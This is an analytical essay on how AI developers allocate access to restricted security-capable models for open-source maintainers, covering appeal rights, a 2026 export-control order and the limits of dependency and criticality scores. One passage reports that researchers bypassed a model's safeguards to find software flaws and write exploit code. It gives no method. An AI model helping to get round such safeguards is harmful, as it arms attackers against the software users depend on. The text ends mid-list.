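In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, developed a tube that stayed in a patient's arm so that a machine could clean their blood repeatedly. Chronic kidney failure had been fatal until then. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with room for only a few patients. Doctors first screened candidates on medical grounds, and generally ruled out children and people over 45. A committee of seven anonymous volunteers then chose among the remaining candidates. The members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and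 a surgeon.

The committee had to make up its own criteria. That November, the journalist Shana Alexander reported in Life magazine that its members considered applicants' sex, marital status, income, net worth, education, occupation and "future potential". In a 1968 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the members of judging people by middle-class standards, such as involvement in scouting and Sunday school, and argued that this put nonconformists at a disadvantage.

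The committee met in private and gave rejected patients no real way to contest its decisions. Its members weren't corrupt, and the doctors had brought in outsiders partly because they didn't want to choose patients alone, but the committee's reputation never recovered. In 1972 Congress largely ended the need to choose among patients by extending Medicare to most people with kidney failure.

The maintainer of an essential library may be a nonconformist, rude, secretive or hostile to AI companies, but none of that changes how many people a fix to the library would protect.

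### Four conditions for a fair procedure

Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a remedy in *Limits to Health Care* (1997). They were writing about private American health insurers, which had to refuse some treatments and could also profit from refusing them. They argued that patients could accept an insurer's limits as legitimate under four conditions. The insurer must publish its decisions and its reasons. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources. Patients must be able to appeal, and the insurer must revise decisions when new evidence or arguments justify it. Finally, voluntary oversight or public regulation must enforce the first three conditions.

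A fair procedure can still produce a bad decision. Allocators that put A, B or C first could all satisfy the conditions. Daniels and Sabin can accept this objection because they offer a test of legitimacy and not a way to find the right answer. The relevance condition still rules out some reasons for a decision, such as an applicant's criticism of the company.

Like queues, open procedures may favour people with time to spare, so a company that wants maintainers' views should probably pay for their time.

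### What rejected applicants can find out

The table compares the terms for individual maintainers in late 2026.

| Programme | Notice of refusal | Explanation | Second chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Open Source | None | None | No appeal |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Email | Published requirements, but no promise of individual reasons | New application after seven days |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Result of the identity check | No details of the checks | Another attempt only if the system offers one |

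Claude for Open Source gives up to 10,000 maintainers a free six-month subscription to Claude Ultra, a more expensive plan than Pro. The subscription doesn't unlock a restricted model, but Ultra is one of the plans that let an individual apply for Defense Access. Ultra's usage allowance also covers some work with Mythos, while Pro's does not.

Anthropic publishes numerical thresholds for applicants, but its *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* lets the company use its "sole discretion" to turn down anyone who meets them. Anthropic contacts only the people it accepts and doesn't commit to a timetable, so a maintainer who has heard nothing for three months can't tell a refusal from a slow review. If Anthropic has overlooked one of their packages, they may never find out, and the terms don't allow appeals.

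The terms also let Anthropic disqualify people for conduct "inconsistent with the spirit of the Program", or remove them if they pose a risk to its reputation. Some flexibility is reasonable, since people may inflate their contribution counts to get a free subscription. But a maintainer who criticises Anthropic in public could fairly wonder whether that counts as a reputational risk. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating in writing that it doesn't.

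A company can justify refusing someone a free subscription by saying that nobody is entitled to a gift. That justification is weaker when the company refuses a maintainer access to a restricted model, because the refusal also affects everyone who runs the maintainer's software.

The Cyber Verification Program comes closer to meeting the conditions. Anthropic lists the evidence each tier requires and emails applicants its decision. In October, it also listed five broad considerations behind a refusal: the nature of the applicant's work, whether Anthropic could verify it, the legal environment and the risk of diversion, whether the applicant mainly served military, intelligence or police customers, and the tier requested. By 2 December, the list had gone from the programme's help page. Even with the list, an applicant would have to guess which consideration had counted against them.

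Reapplying after seven days works well for someone who forgot a document. It helps much less when a reviewer misread a good application, because the applicant doesn't know what to correct and Anthropic doesn't promise a different reviewer. In an appeal, a second person would look at the first decision and could overturn it.

OpenAI offers individuals less recourse. According to its help page, support staff cannot override the result if an account remains ineligible, or explain the checks behind it. A staff reply in the community forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem* is stricter, stating that a denied verification "currently does not support retries or appeals". In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported four or five failed attempts, although the identity check seemed to succeed each time. A teammate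 gained access after trying different devices, which suggests a technical fault more than a judgement about trust.

The hardest case to defend began with a fault in OpenAI's own verification. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user who lost Daybreak Blue to the fault after more than a month says they reapplied as instructed and the system refused the new application. Support replied that it couldn't restore the earlier result. Forum complaints show how little a person can do when this happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people whose applications go smoothly seldom post. OpenAI handles some removals better, for example by telling people which requirement they no longer meet when their security settings or plan change.

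Organisations also sign broad terms. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, as it stood in August, let the company end a customer's access without a refund, again in its "sole discretion". Contracts often contain such clauses, but a large customer can appeal informally by calling its account manager, an option a volunteer doesn't have.

None of these terms gives an outside body the power to check whether decisions are fair. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access, so it can't judge those decisions independently. An applicant who thought the government's objection was mistaken would have no neutral body to turn to. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that tiers are defensible only with accountability, including published criteria and recourse for people who are excluded.

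### The June 2026 export-control directive

A government can also override a company's decisions about access. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

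Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could repeat the test with the public models it named.

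The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

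The partial approval was particularly awkward for independent maintainers. The letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), covered listed organisations and "their foreign national employees". A Finnish engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a Finnish volunteer who maintained the same software could not. Access depended on people's employers, which has little to do with how many users they protect.

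The immediate harm to maintainers abroad was probably small, because few people outside large organisations had Mythos 5, Fable 5 already blocked much security work, and older models kept running. The greater harm is that they now have less reason to rely on a restricted American model. A maintainer who builds a release process around one could lose access within hours, perhaps while fixing a flaw under embargo.

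The next order could also affect only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Some individual applicants now show Anthropic a passport, which would reveal their nationality, though a driving licence usually doesn't. In June, American companies lost access along with everyone else, so they had good reason to press for its return. If an AI developer could exclude only foreigners, maintainers abroad would lose those allies.

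The directive met none of Daniels and Sabin's conditions for the people it affected. The government didn't publish detailed reasons, and maintainers had no way to appeal. Anthropic objected at the time that governments should block releases only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A maintainer whom Anthropic turns down for Claude for Open Source without notice could ask it for the same kind of process, although losing a free subscription is much less serious.

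### Two proposals for outside rules

In a paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the American cable company Comcast propose public rules, called "Responsible Advanced Access", for early access to AI models. They base the idea on coordinated disclosure. Researchers and software companies used to fight over how to report flaws, until response teams and standards bodies developed rules that both sides could predict. Garg and his co-authors think early access needs similar rules because no single company knows what software every sector runs.

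They want a public framework to answer five questions:

- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return, such as handling the model securely and sharing what they learn?
- In what order does access expand?
- Who brings the parties together?
- Who writes the rules on use, misuse and penalties?

These questions cover much of what the companies leave unclear, but none of them is about appeals. Even with excellent eligibility rules, an applicant could have no remedy when somebody misapplies them. The conveners the paper suggests are also mostly American bodies organised around industries such as communications, where volunteer maintainers have no obvious representation.

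Comcast has a stake in who qualifies, because the paper would base eligibility partly on how much damage disrupting an organisation would do, which favours a large network operator. Garg and a co-author also hold posts on the communications industry's coordinating council, and the paper suggests such councils as conveners. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to let other people write the eligibility rules.

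The Eclipse Foundation's *We All Depend on Open Source* addresses the international problem. The Brussels-based foundation, which hosts open-source projects, published it about three weeks after the directive, in response to a new scheme for coordinating repairs. It didn't name the scheme, which was probably Akrites. Eclipse supports coordination but objects to keeping the world's unpatched open-source flaws in one repository that is likely to fall under US law.

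Eclipse calls for a federation in which separate bodies follow shared practices and no country or company controls the whole. It also wants a binding promise not to discriminate in access to AI security tools, so that no export order can cut defenders off. Its precedents include the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States helped create but which is based in Vienna and answers to many governments. Eclipse concedes that none of its precedents works perfectly.

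A promise to treat all nationalities alike would be hard to enforce, because an American company that made it would still have to obey export-control orders. Guaranteeing equal treatment would require a treaty, a change in American law or a comparable model hosted elsewhere. Somebody would also have to decide whether the promise covers people in countries under sanctions.

Federation also carries a security risk. Suppose each body has a 1% chance a year of leaking the flaws it holds. If ten bodies each keep a full copy, the chance that at least one leaks everything in a given year is nearly 10%. If each body keeps only its own tenth, a leak exposes far less, but the bodies will find it harder to spot duplicate reports. Eclipse would have to decide how much the bodies share before anyone could compare its plan with a central repository.

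### When the allocator has something to gain

AI companies don't allocate access as disinterested referees. Axios pointed out in June that selective access lets them keep dangerous capabilities from attackers while earning money from those capabilities, at a time when both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering selling shares to the public. An allocator may also have three kinds of tie to applicants:

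- It may sell to them. A bank that gets early access may go on to buy much more computing.
- It may compete with them. Google makes rival models, and security firms sell scanners that compete with Claude Security.
- It may depend on them. Anthropic runs on other companies' chips and data centres, and several of those companies were among Glasswing's first partners.

Amazon has all three ties to Anthropic. It buys and resells Anthropic's models, builds its own, supplies computing and owns part of the company. A report by Amazon's researchers also prompted the June directive. There is no evidence that the researchers had a commercial motive, and as an investor Amazon had good reason to want Fable 5 to succeed. But with so many overlapping interests, outsiders can't easily tell the reasons for any particular decision.

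Governments have mixed interests too. The National Security Agency was using Mythos when the directive arrived, according to Nextgov. The agency protects American systems but also collects foreign intelligence, and intelligence agencies can have reasons to keep some flaws unrepaired. The US government was also in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

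Existing rules address only small parts of the problem. Claude for Open Source excludes Anthropic's staff, contractors and their families, but has no rule about applicants who work for Anthropic's investors or largest customers. OpenAI states that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee Daybreak access, which leaves open whether a purchase improves an applicant's chances.

Acceptance rates could help to show whether a company favours its existing customers, if outsiders read them carefully. Suppose 200 customers and 800 other organisations apply. The company accepts 70% of applicants that have a security certificate and 30% of those that don't, without looking at its sales records. If 150 of the customers and 200 of the others have certificates, the company accepts 60% of its customers and 40% of everyone else. The gap comes entirely from the certificates, so critics would have to show that the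 certificate is a poor test of security or that it unfairly excludes small projects.

A company could also hide sales records from its reviewers and send competitors' applications to an outside panel. These steps are fairly cheap, but they wouldn't deal with pressure from a government that regulates the company and may also be its customer. RUSI argues that a standard shared across the industry would make such pressure easier to resist, because each company now negotiates alone.

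### How much speed and secrecy can excuse

AI developers can reply that they have to act quickly and can't explain everything. Attackers will soon have similar models, and time reviewers spend on appeals leaves less time for admitting defenders. Publishing the exact details of the identity checks would help impostors pass them, and publishing a list of everyone with access to a powerful model would help thieves choose which accounts to steal.

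Speed is a weaker argument against explanations and appeals than it seems. Suppose the company rejects 1,000 of 5,000 applicants. At five minutes each, writing them short explanations takes 83 hours. If 300 appeal and a second reviewer spends half an hour on each case, that adds 150 hours. A team with 200 hours a week could do all 233 hours of work in little more than a week, and some of the appeals would admit defenders whom the company had wrongly rejected.

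The need for speed is a better reason to act before hearing from the user in an emergency. If a company sees an account attacking a hospital, it should cut off access first and hear the user's explanation afterwards. It could still promise that a different person will review the decision within, say, a week.

The need for secrecy also varies. A company can keep private how it detects forged passports and still tell an applicant that their identity check failed, their work fell outside the programme or they needed stronger evidence. Without naming anyone, it can publish how many people it refused on each ground and how many appeals succeeded. Anthropic has even less reason to keep the recipients of Claude for Open Source secret, because they already give it permission to name them and their projects.

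For more sensitive programmes, a company could wait six months before publishing the names of recipient organisations, except any that would still be in danger. Maintainers would learn the names too late to challenge that round, but they could see whether it included any open-source projects and argue for a different choice in the next.

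## What dependence graphs and criticality scores can tell an allocator

Even with a fair procedure, reviewers need evidence of how many people depend on each project. They can collect some numbers automatically, such as how many packages need a project, how often people download it and how many programmers work on it. These numbers help estimate how many people an attack would affect, which is the first term in the harm-averted formula. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of an attack, or how far a restricted model would reduce that chance.

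### Counting dependents in a six-package graph

Suppose four applications use a framework called F, and F uses a library called L to unpack compressed files. The dependence graph has an arrow from each application to F and another from F to L. F has four direct dependents and L has one. But a flaw in L could also affect the four applications, which are its transitive dependents, so L has five dependents in all. An allocator who looks only at direct dependents will rank F well above L, although an attack through L could do at least as much damage.

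PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, accounts for indirect links differently. It models someone who starts at a random package and keeps moving. At each step they have an 85% chance of following an arrow to something the package needs and a 15% chance of jumping to a random package. L needs nothing, so they always jump from L. A package's PageRank is the share of time they spend there.

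No arrows lead to the applications, so the traveller reaches them only by jumping, and each has the same share, *x*. F gets *x* from jumps plus 85% of the four applications' combined share, for a total of 4.4*x*. L gets *x* from jumps plus 85% of F's share, for a total of 4.74*x*. The six shares add up to 100%, so *x* is 7.6%, F has 33.5% and L has 36.1%.

In Katz centrality, another common measure, every package starts with one point and also receives a fixed fraction of each direct dependent's score. If the fraction is one half, each application scores 1, F scores 3 and L scores 2.5. L overtakes F only if the fraction is above three quarters, so the ranking depends on which fraction the researcher picks.

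Betweenness centrality counts how many of the shortest routes between other packages pass through a given package. F lies on all four routes from the applications to L, but L scores zero because every route that reaches it ends there.

| Measure | Each application | F | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dependents | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| All dependents | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| PageRank | 7.6% | 33.5% | 36.1% |
| Katz centrality (fraction of one half) | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
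| Betweenness centrality | 0 | 4 | 0 |

These measures pick out important software in practice. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) found that, in a sample of Java packages, most of the packages with the highest PageRank were core infrastructure libraries. For an allocator, though, the count of all dependents is probably the most useful measure, because a flaw in L can hurt an application as badly as a flaw in F. PageRank can mislead. If F starts using a second library, PageRank splits F's contribution between the two, so L's score drops to 20.3%, far below F's 31.1%, even though as many packages need L as before.

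The full count can also overstate the danger, because if an application never uses the part of F that calls L, an attacker may have no way to reach the flaw.

### How the OpenSSF criticality score works

The criticality score of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) combines ten inputs, of which only one is meant to count dependents. The programmer Rob Pike designed the formula:

*score = sum of [weight × log(1 + value) ÷ log(1 + value or cap, whichever is larger)] ÷ sum of weights*

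Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 100 contributors to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. A value at or above the cap gets the full weight. The table applies the default weights to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, using the sample figures in OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Criticality Score (Beta)*. A commit is a saved change to the code, and an issue is a bug report or request.

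| Input | Weight | Cap | Kubernetes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 87 | 0.934 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 3,999 | 1.948 |
| Organisations they belong to | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.747 |
| Commits per week | 1 | 1,000 | 97.2 | 0.664 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 | 70 | 0.500 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3,062 | 0.471 |
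| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,395 | 0.500 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 5.5 | 0.675 |
| Mentions in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | 454,393 | 1.985 |
| **Total** | **8.5** | | | **8.424** |

Dividing 8.424 by 8.5 gives 0.991, the score that OpenSSF reports. The negative weight is easy to mishandle. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* includes a worked example that adds the weights up to 9.5 instead of 8.5, so a sample project gets 0.841 when it should get 0.941.

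The score mostly measures how active a project is. A project can get up to 6.5 points for its contributors, organisations, commits, releases, issues and comments, but only 2 for its dependents. OpenSSF estimates dependents by counting how often commit messages mention the project, a method it calls "hack-ish", because software in C and C++ has no standard package graph.

A hypothetical library as old as Kubernetes, with as many mentions but only one contributor, one commit a week and no releases or issues, would have a criticality score of 0.41. If its maintainer took three months off, the score would fall to 0.37, even though the library would be just as important and would arguably need more help. A tenfold rise in contributors also adds more to a typical score (about 0.06) than a tenfold rise in mentions (about 0.04).

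OpenSSF chose these inputs because busy projects tend to be widely used, which is plausible. But in April 2023 somebody asked on OpenSSF's issue page how it had validated the metrics and algorithm, and the question was still open that August.

### Evidence from company code and package registries

Public graphs leave out the private software that companies write for themselves, so the Linux Foundation and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science used data from firms that scan it. Their second census (Linux Foundation, 2022) drew on over half a million observations of software in use at thousands of companies to identify more than a thousand of the most widely deployed application libraries. They published the results as eight lists of 500 packages rather than one ranking. The lists differed, for example, in whether they counted indirect use.

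A third census, in December 2024, used more than 12 million observations from over 10,000 companies. It examined the 50 most used projects outside npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. In 40% of them, one or two developers had made over 80% of the previous year's commits.

The censuses are the best public evidence of private use, but they draw on companies that pay for code scanning. Those companies aren't typical, and a rural clinic probably isn't among them. The second census also leaves out much of the operating system because it covered application libraries.

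*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped 676,539 npm packages and the 4.5 million dependencies between them as of April 2018. The average package depended directly on only 2.8 others, but anyone who installed it was trusting about 80 packages and 40 maintainers. The average package had about 230 direct and indirect dependents, while each of the top five had between 134,774 and 166,086, or 20 to 25% of the registry.

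Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 npm maintainers would halve the risk from hijacked accounts. That suggests a small programme can protect a lot of software, but preventing hijacked accounts is a different task from fixing mistakes in code, and npm has grown several times larger since the study.

*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) also considers how much a Python package could improve. It gives each package a maintenance score from 0 to 10, then multiplies the possible change in that score by the number of packages it would affect, including the package itself. If L scores 2, raising it to 10 gains 8 points for each of six packages, or 48. If F already scores 9, it can gain only 1 point for each of five packages, or 5. This measure is closer to harm averted than a count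 of dependents, because it gives less credit to projects that are already well maintained.

Of 718,750 Python packages, 730 accounted for about 80% of the total impact. Among existing support schemes, Ecosyste.ms, which funds widely reused projects, covered 97 packages that accounted for 25.9% of the possible improvement. GitHub Sponsors, where donors pick whom to support, covered 20,433 packages that accounted for 27.9%. Choosing by reuse therefore captured almost as much of the possible improvement with less than 0.5% as many packages.

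The model's maintenance score depends on commits and issues over the past 90 days, so a finished library that needs no changes looks neglected. The paper treats the jump to 10 as an upper limit and doesn't predict that support would achieve it.

Different measures of importance often rank packages differently. In the same data, the rank correlation between PageRank and downloads was 0.31, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. Most of these packages matter to very few people, so the correlation among the top few hundred could be higher or lower.

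### Whether highly ranked projects have more flaws to find

A project can have millions of users and hardly any flaws left. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) tested whether the number of dependents helps to find vulnerable code. For ten packages with known vulnerabilities, it ranked the functions in their dependencies and checked what share of the top ten belonged to a dependency with a documented flaw. That share was 23% when it ranked functions by number of dependents, 42% when it used features of the code itself, and 38% when it combined the two.

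Ten packages are too few to generalise from, and whether a flaw is documented depends partly on who has looked for it. But the result makes sense, because the number of dependents is a guide to how many people a flaw would hurt, and there is no strong reason it should also predict whether the flaw exists.

*Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes a more practical test, a large search for memory flaws using small AI models. After the first rounds, searching selected types of program, such as those that read documents or video files, turned up few flaws, most of them minor. Choosing projects by GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark or recommend a project, brought in abandoned and hobby projects. The researchers replaced stars with a ranking of 4,245 C and C++ projects by reach, using data on which Linux distributions package them, how many Debian packages need them and how many Debian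 users install them. This worked better, but the top-ranked projects, like project A, were already well guarded. For the final rounds, the researchers switched to widely packaged projects that were mostly outside OSS-Fuzz, Google's free automated testing service.

### What the numbers leave out

**Copied code.** A programmer can paste L's code into an application instead of listing L as a dependency. The graph has no arrow between the application and L, and a new release of L doesn't repair the copy. Copying is very common. *DéjàVu* (Lopes et al., 2017) compared 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects and found that only 85 million were unique.

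**System libraries.** The Python registry, PyPI, lists the Python packages a program needs, but not system libraries such as OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (Tatschner, Heinl and colleagues, 2025) uses NixOS, a Linux distribution whose records cover both. The resulting graph had 82,011 packages and 273,681 dependencies. The compression library zlib had the highest Katz centrality among packages with unpatched flaws.

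Many companies rebuild and test their software automatically, and each build may download every package again. A company that runs 1,000 builds a day without saving copies adds 30,000 downloads a month for one package. A manufacturer might download the same package once and install it on a million devices.

Dependence counts don't show what the code does. In the NixOS graph, 6,028 packages depended on Texinfo, which formats documentation, and only 663 depended on curl, which transfers data over the internet. Attackers can send malicious data to a program that uses curl far more easily than they can exploit a manual's formatting. Programming habits also distort the counts. Haskell was the second most common language among the most central projects because Haskell programmers spread basic functions across many small packages, while other languages put them in one standard library.

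Asking people which software matters would fill some of these gaps but create new ones. *Biomedical Open Source Software* (2024) found packages that were central to the tools scientists use but mentioned in hardly any papers.

### What the scores would have shown about XZ Utils

The backdoor that Jia Tan put in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024 shows why an allocator's choice of dependence graph matters. Its target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. The official version of OpenSSH didn't depend on xz, but some Linux distributions, including Debian and Fedora, had modified it to report its status to systemd, the program that manages Linux services, and systemd's library loaded xz. A graph of OpenSSH's official dependencies would have missed this connection, while a graph of Debian's modified packages could have shown it.

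Measures of activity would have given false reassurance. Jia Tan's patches added commits and a contributor, both of which raise an OpenSSF score, and the number of maintainers would have risen from one to two. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) emphasises that the attackers manipulated the whole development process as well as the code. Attackers who do this can easily fool a score based on signs of a healthy process.

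A list of widely used projects with very few maintainers would have included xz, but also many others. Among the 165 central projects that Tatschner and colleagues examined closely, the most common backer was a single person, and only 15.7% were backed by a company. Tsakpinis and colleagues classed 311 of their 730 high-impact packages as having one maintainer. That figure is approximate, because they assumed that any project in a personal GitHub account had one maintainer and that every member of an organisation maintained the projects it owned.

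Someone would have had to read xz's mailing list to see what set it apart, including Lasse Collin's message about his mental health and the complaints from users who wanted him to hand over control.

### Claude for Open Source's thresholds

Anthropic uses several of these measures to decide who can get a free subscription through Claude for Open Source. An applicant needs to meet only one of the programme's criteria. These have changed a lot since it began, as Willison's *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (2026) and Anthropic's current page show.

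| Measure | 27 February 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 5,000 | Not listed |
| Monthly downloads | 1 million, npm only | 200,000, across any public registries |
| Dependents | Not listed | 500 repositories or 100 packages |
| OpenSSF criticality score | Not listed | 0.4 |

Maintainers can also qualify by holding a role in a recognised foundation or language project, having 100 changes accepted into other people's projects in a year, or accepting changes from 20 outside contributors.

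The new criteria are much better than stars and the npm rule. Stars measure how many people have noticed a project, which favours applications over the libraries inside them. The npm rule shut out Python and Rust packages that had few stars. Counting dependents tells an allocator more about how much other software relies on a project.

L's maintainer could still have trouble, even if thousands of applications used L's framework. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 100 packages include transitive dependents. It has a separate, discretionary track and gives packages that many projects need indirectly as an example for it, which suggests that the main count may miss them. Maintainers using that track can explain their project's importance in up to 500 words. A C library such as xz may also need the discretionary track, because most people get xz with their operating system rather than from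 the registries that Anthropic names.

The hypothetical library with one maintainer would narrowly qualify with its OpenSSF score of 0.41, but it would no longer qualify after the three-month break. Applicants must also have made a public open-source contribution within the past 90 days, so a maintainer recovering from burnout could be ineligible regardless of their project's score.

These mistakes matter less than they would for a restricted model, because only a subscription is at stake. In February, the plan offered was worth $200 a month, so a wrongly rejected maintainer missed out on $1,200 worth of service over six months.

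OpenAI started a similar programme in March, including "conditional access to Codex Security", its tool for finding flaws. Willison (2026), in *Codex for Open Source*, noted that the application form asked about stars, downloads and the project's importance, but that OpenAI didn't publish thresholds. Applicants can't aim for an unpublished threshold, but they also can't check whether OpenAI applied it correctly.

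### When a number brings rewards or duties

People have more reason to manipulate a measure once it affects what they receive. The clearest case is tea.xyz, a scheme to reward open-source projects with cryptocurrency tokens. It ranked them by teaRank, a measure inspired by PageRank, so people flooded npm with worthless packages that listed one another as dependencies.

Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, found 71,710 of these packages, about 2% of everything on npm. They checked 100 by hand and found no mistakes. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reported more than 150,000, up from the 15,000 that researchers had reported in April 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*, earlier reports had traced about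 80,000 packages to 18 accounts, and the packages contained code that kept generating and publishing more.

Spam made up 532 of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, but none of the 1,000 with the most total dependents, direct and transitive. A spammer can publish thousands of packages that depend on their own, but can't easily persuade the maintainers of a popular framework to use it. Without that, the spam package won't match a library with hundreds of thousands of transitive dependents. A lower threshold is easier to reach with fake packages. L has five dependents, so 95 fake ones would bring it to Anthropic's threshold of 100.

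Stars can also be bought. Swierzy and colleagues cite a 2023 report that found prices of €0.08 for stars that GitHub removed within a month and €0.80 for more convincing ones. At those prices, 5,000 stars cost €400 or €4,000. Buying the cheaper stars would have been a profitable way to get a $1,200 subscription if Anthropic had made its decision before GitHub removed them. Downloads cost even less to fake, since a script that fetches a package every 13 seconds will reach 200,000 in a month.

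*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) found that most fake stars promoted short-lived malware projects. The fake stars attracted genuine attention for less than two months and later became a liability. They could still mislead an allocator who decides in the first few weeks.

A score that combines several measures can still be manipulated if they share a weak point. SourceRank, a popularity score from Libraries.io, has 18 inputs. *SourceBroken* (2025) found that an attacker could manipulate five of them at once by listing a legitimate project's web address as a malicious package's own.

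Anthropic's terms let it discount trivial or automated activity and disqualify people who inflate their numbers, and applicants need a GitHub account at least two years old. These rules should stop crude cheating, but they depend on somebody examining the applications.

Duties, by contrast, give maintainers a reason to look less important. In July 2022, PyPI labelled the top 1% of its projects by downloads, about 3,500 of them, as critical. Their maintainers would have to use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, and Google offered 4,000 free security keys. Markus Unterwaditzer, who maintained a small package called atomicwrites, objected to doing unpaid work so that companies could meet their security standards. He deleted the package and uploaded it again to shed the label. The deletion removed the old versions, and software that needed them stopped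 building until PyPI restored them.

The programmer Armin Ronacher objected to a registry placing extra obligations on people because their work had become popular, and he worried that stricter ones would follow. He did not object to two-factor authentication itself. PyPI's defenders could reply that one stolen password might affect millions of people and that complying took minutes. In 2023, PyPI ended the distinction between popular projects and others by requiring everyone to use two-factor authentication by the end of the year.

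An AI company could face the same dispute if it attached duties to priority access, such as a deadline for fixing every flaw the model finds. Some maintainers of essential projects would then prefer a lower rank.

### Whether a public ranking helps attackers

Attackers could use a list of the most important projects to choose targets, but they can already calculate the ranking from the same downloadable dependency data. Past attacks also suggest that they care about more than rank. In 2018, attackers took over the npm package event-stream after its maintainer gave a stranger publishing rights. It had 5,466 dependents, and 1,165 other packages had at least as many. Attackers also hijacked eslint-scope, which ranked below 347 other packages on a measure that included development tools. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that attackers consider many important packages and look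 for one they can compromise.

A ranking by reach alone gives attackers little help. The danger is greater if an allocator also publishes which projects have an exhausted maintainer, no outside testing and no access to a restricted model, because that information takes work to collect and points to the easiest targets. A company could publish its method and the range of scores it accepted, but keep reviewers' notes on each project's weaknesses private until someone has dealt with them.

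Secrecy about the method itself buys less. Tea kept its thresholds for detecting spam secret, and spammers still filled the top of its ranking.

### Using scores for a shortlist

Scores are good enough to decide which projects a person should review. If reviewers spent an hour on each of the 730 Python packages that account for most of the modelled impact, a team with 200 hours a week would finish in under four weeks. Reviewing all 718,750 packages would take the same team about 69 years. The Linux Foundation already does roughly this to choose projects for its public index. It uses the OpenSSF score to find candidates outside its own foundations, then removes duplicates and projects that contain only documentation.

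A shortlist should include any project that ranks highly on at least one sensible measure, because each measure misses different projects. For example, an allocator could combine the top of a Linux distribution's graph, the top of each language's registry and the census lists, then let maintainers nominate projects that all of these missed. Swierzy and colleagues suggest catching fakes by looking at how the numbers have changed over time, questioning projects with many dependents but few downloads, and checking whether projects already known to be genuine rely on the candidate.

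Criticality scores are a poor basis for the final order. They reflect little about what the code does, whether someone else is already testing it, or whether its maintainer could use a model, and any of these can matter more than a tenfold difference in dependents. A reviewer may reasonably put a library with 100,000 dependents ahead of one with ten unless there is good evidence for doing otherwise, but the difference between scores of 0.41 and 0.39 doesn't justify giving one maintainer access and refusing another.

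## Whether access to the model is what maintainers lack

Every ranking of maintainers assumes that a maintainer with access to a restricted model will fix more flaws than one without it. That is probably true for a project that has nobody to find its flaws. But if the maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, access may only add to their backlog.

The comparison with medicine is weakest here. A donated kidney helps one patient, but a patch can protect everyone who installs it, copying it costs almost nothing, and someone other than the maintainer can run the scan that leads to it. However, publishing a patch can also reveal the flaw to attackers before everyone has installed the fix. For this reason, the founders of Akrites, an industry coalition for repairing open-source software, promised in *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* to judge their success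 by how widely people install patches, not by how many they publish.

### When one recipient is enough

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian distinguished three ways in which people's efforts can combine to make a system secure. Security may depend on the total of everyone's effort, on the effort of whoever does least (the weakest link), or on the effort of whoever does most (the best effort). If *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the efforts of *n* people, the three cases are:

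- total effort: *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ*
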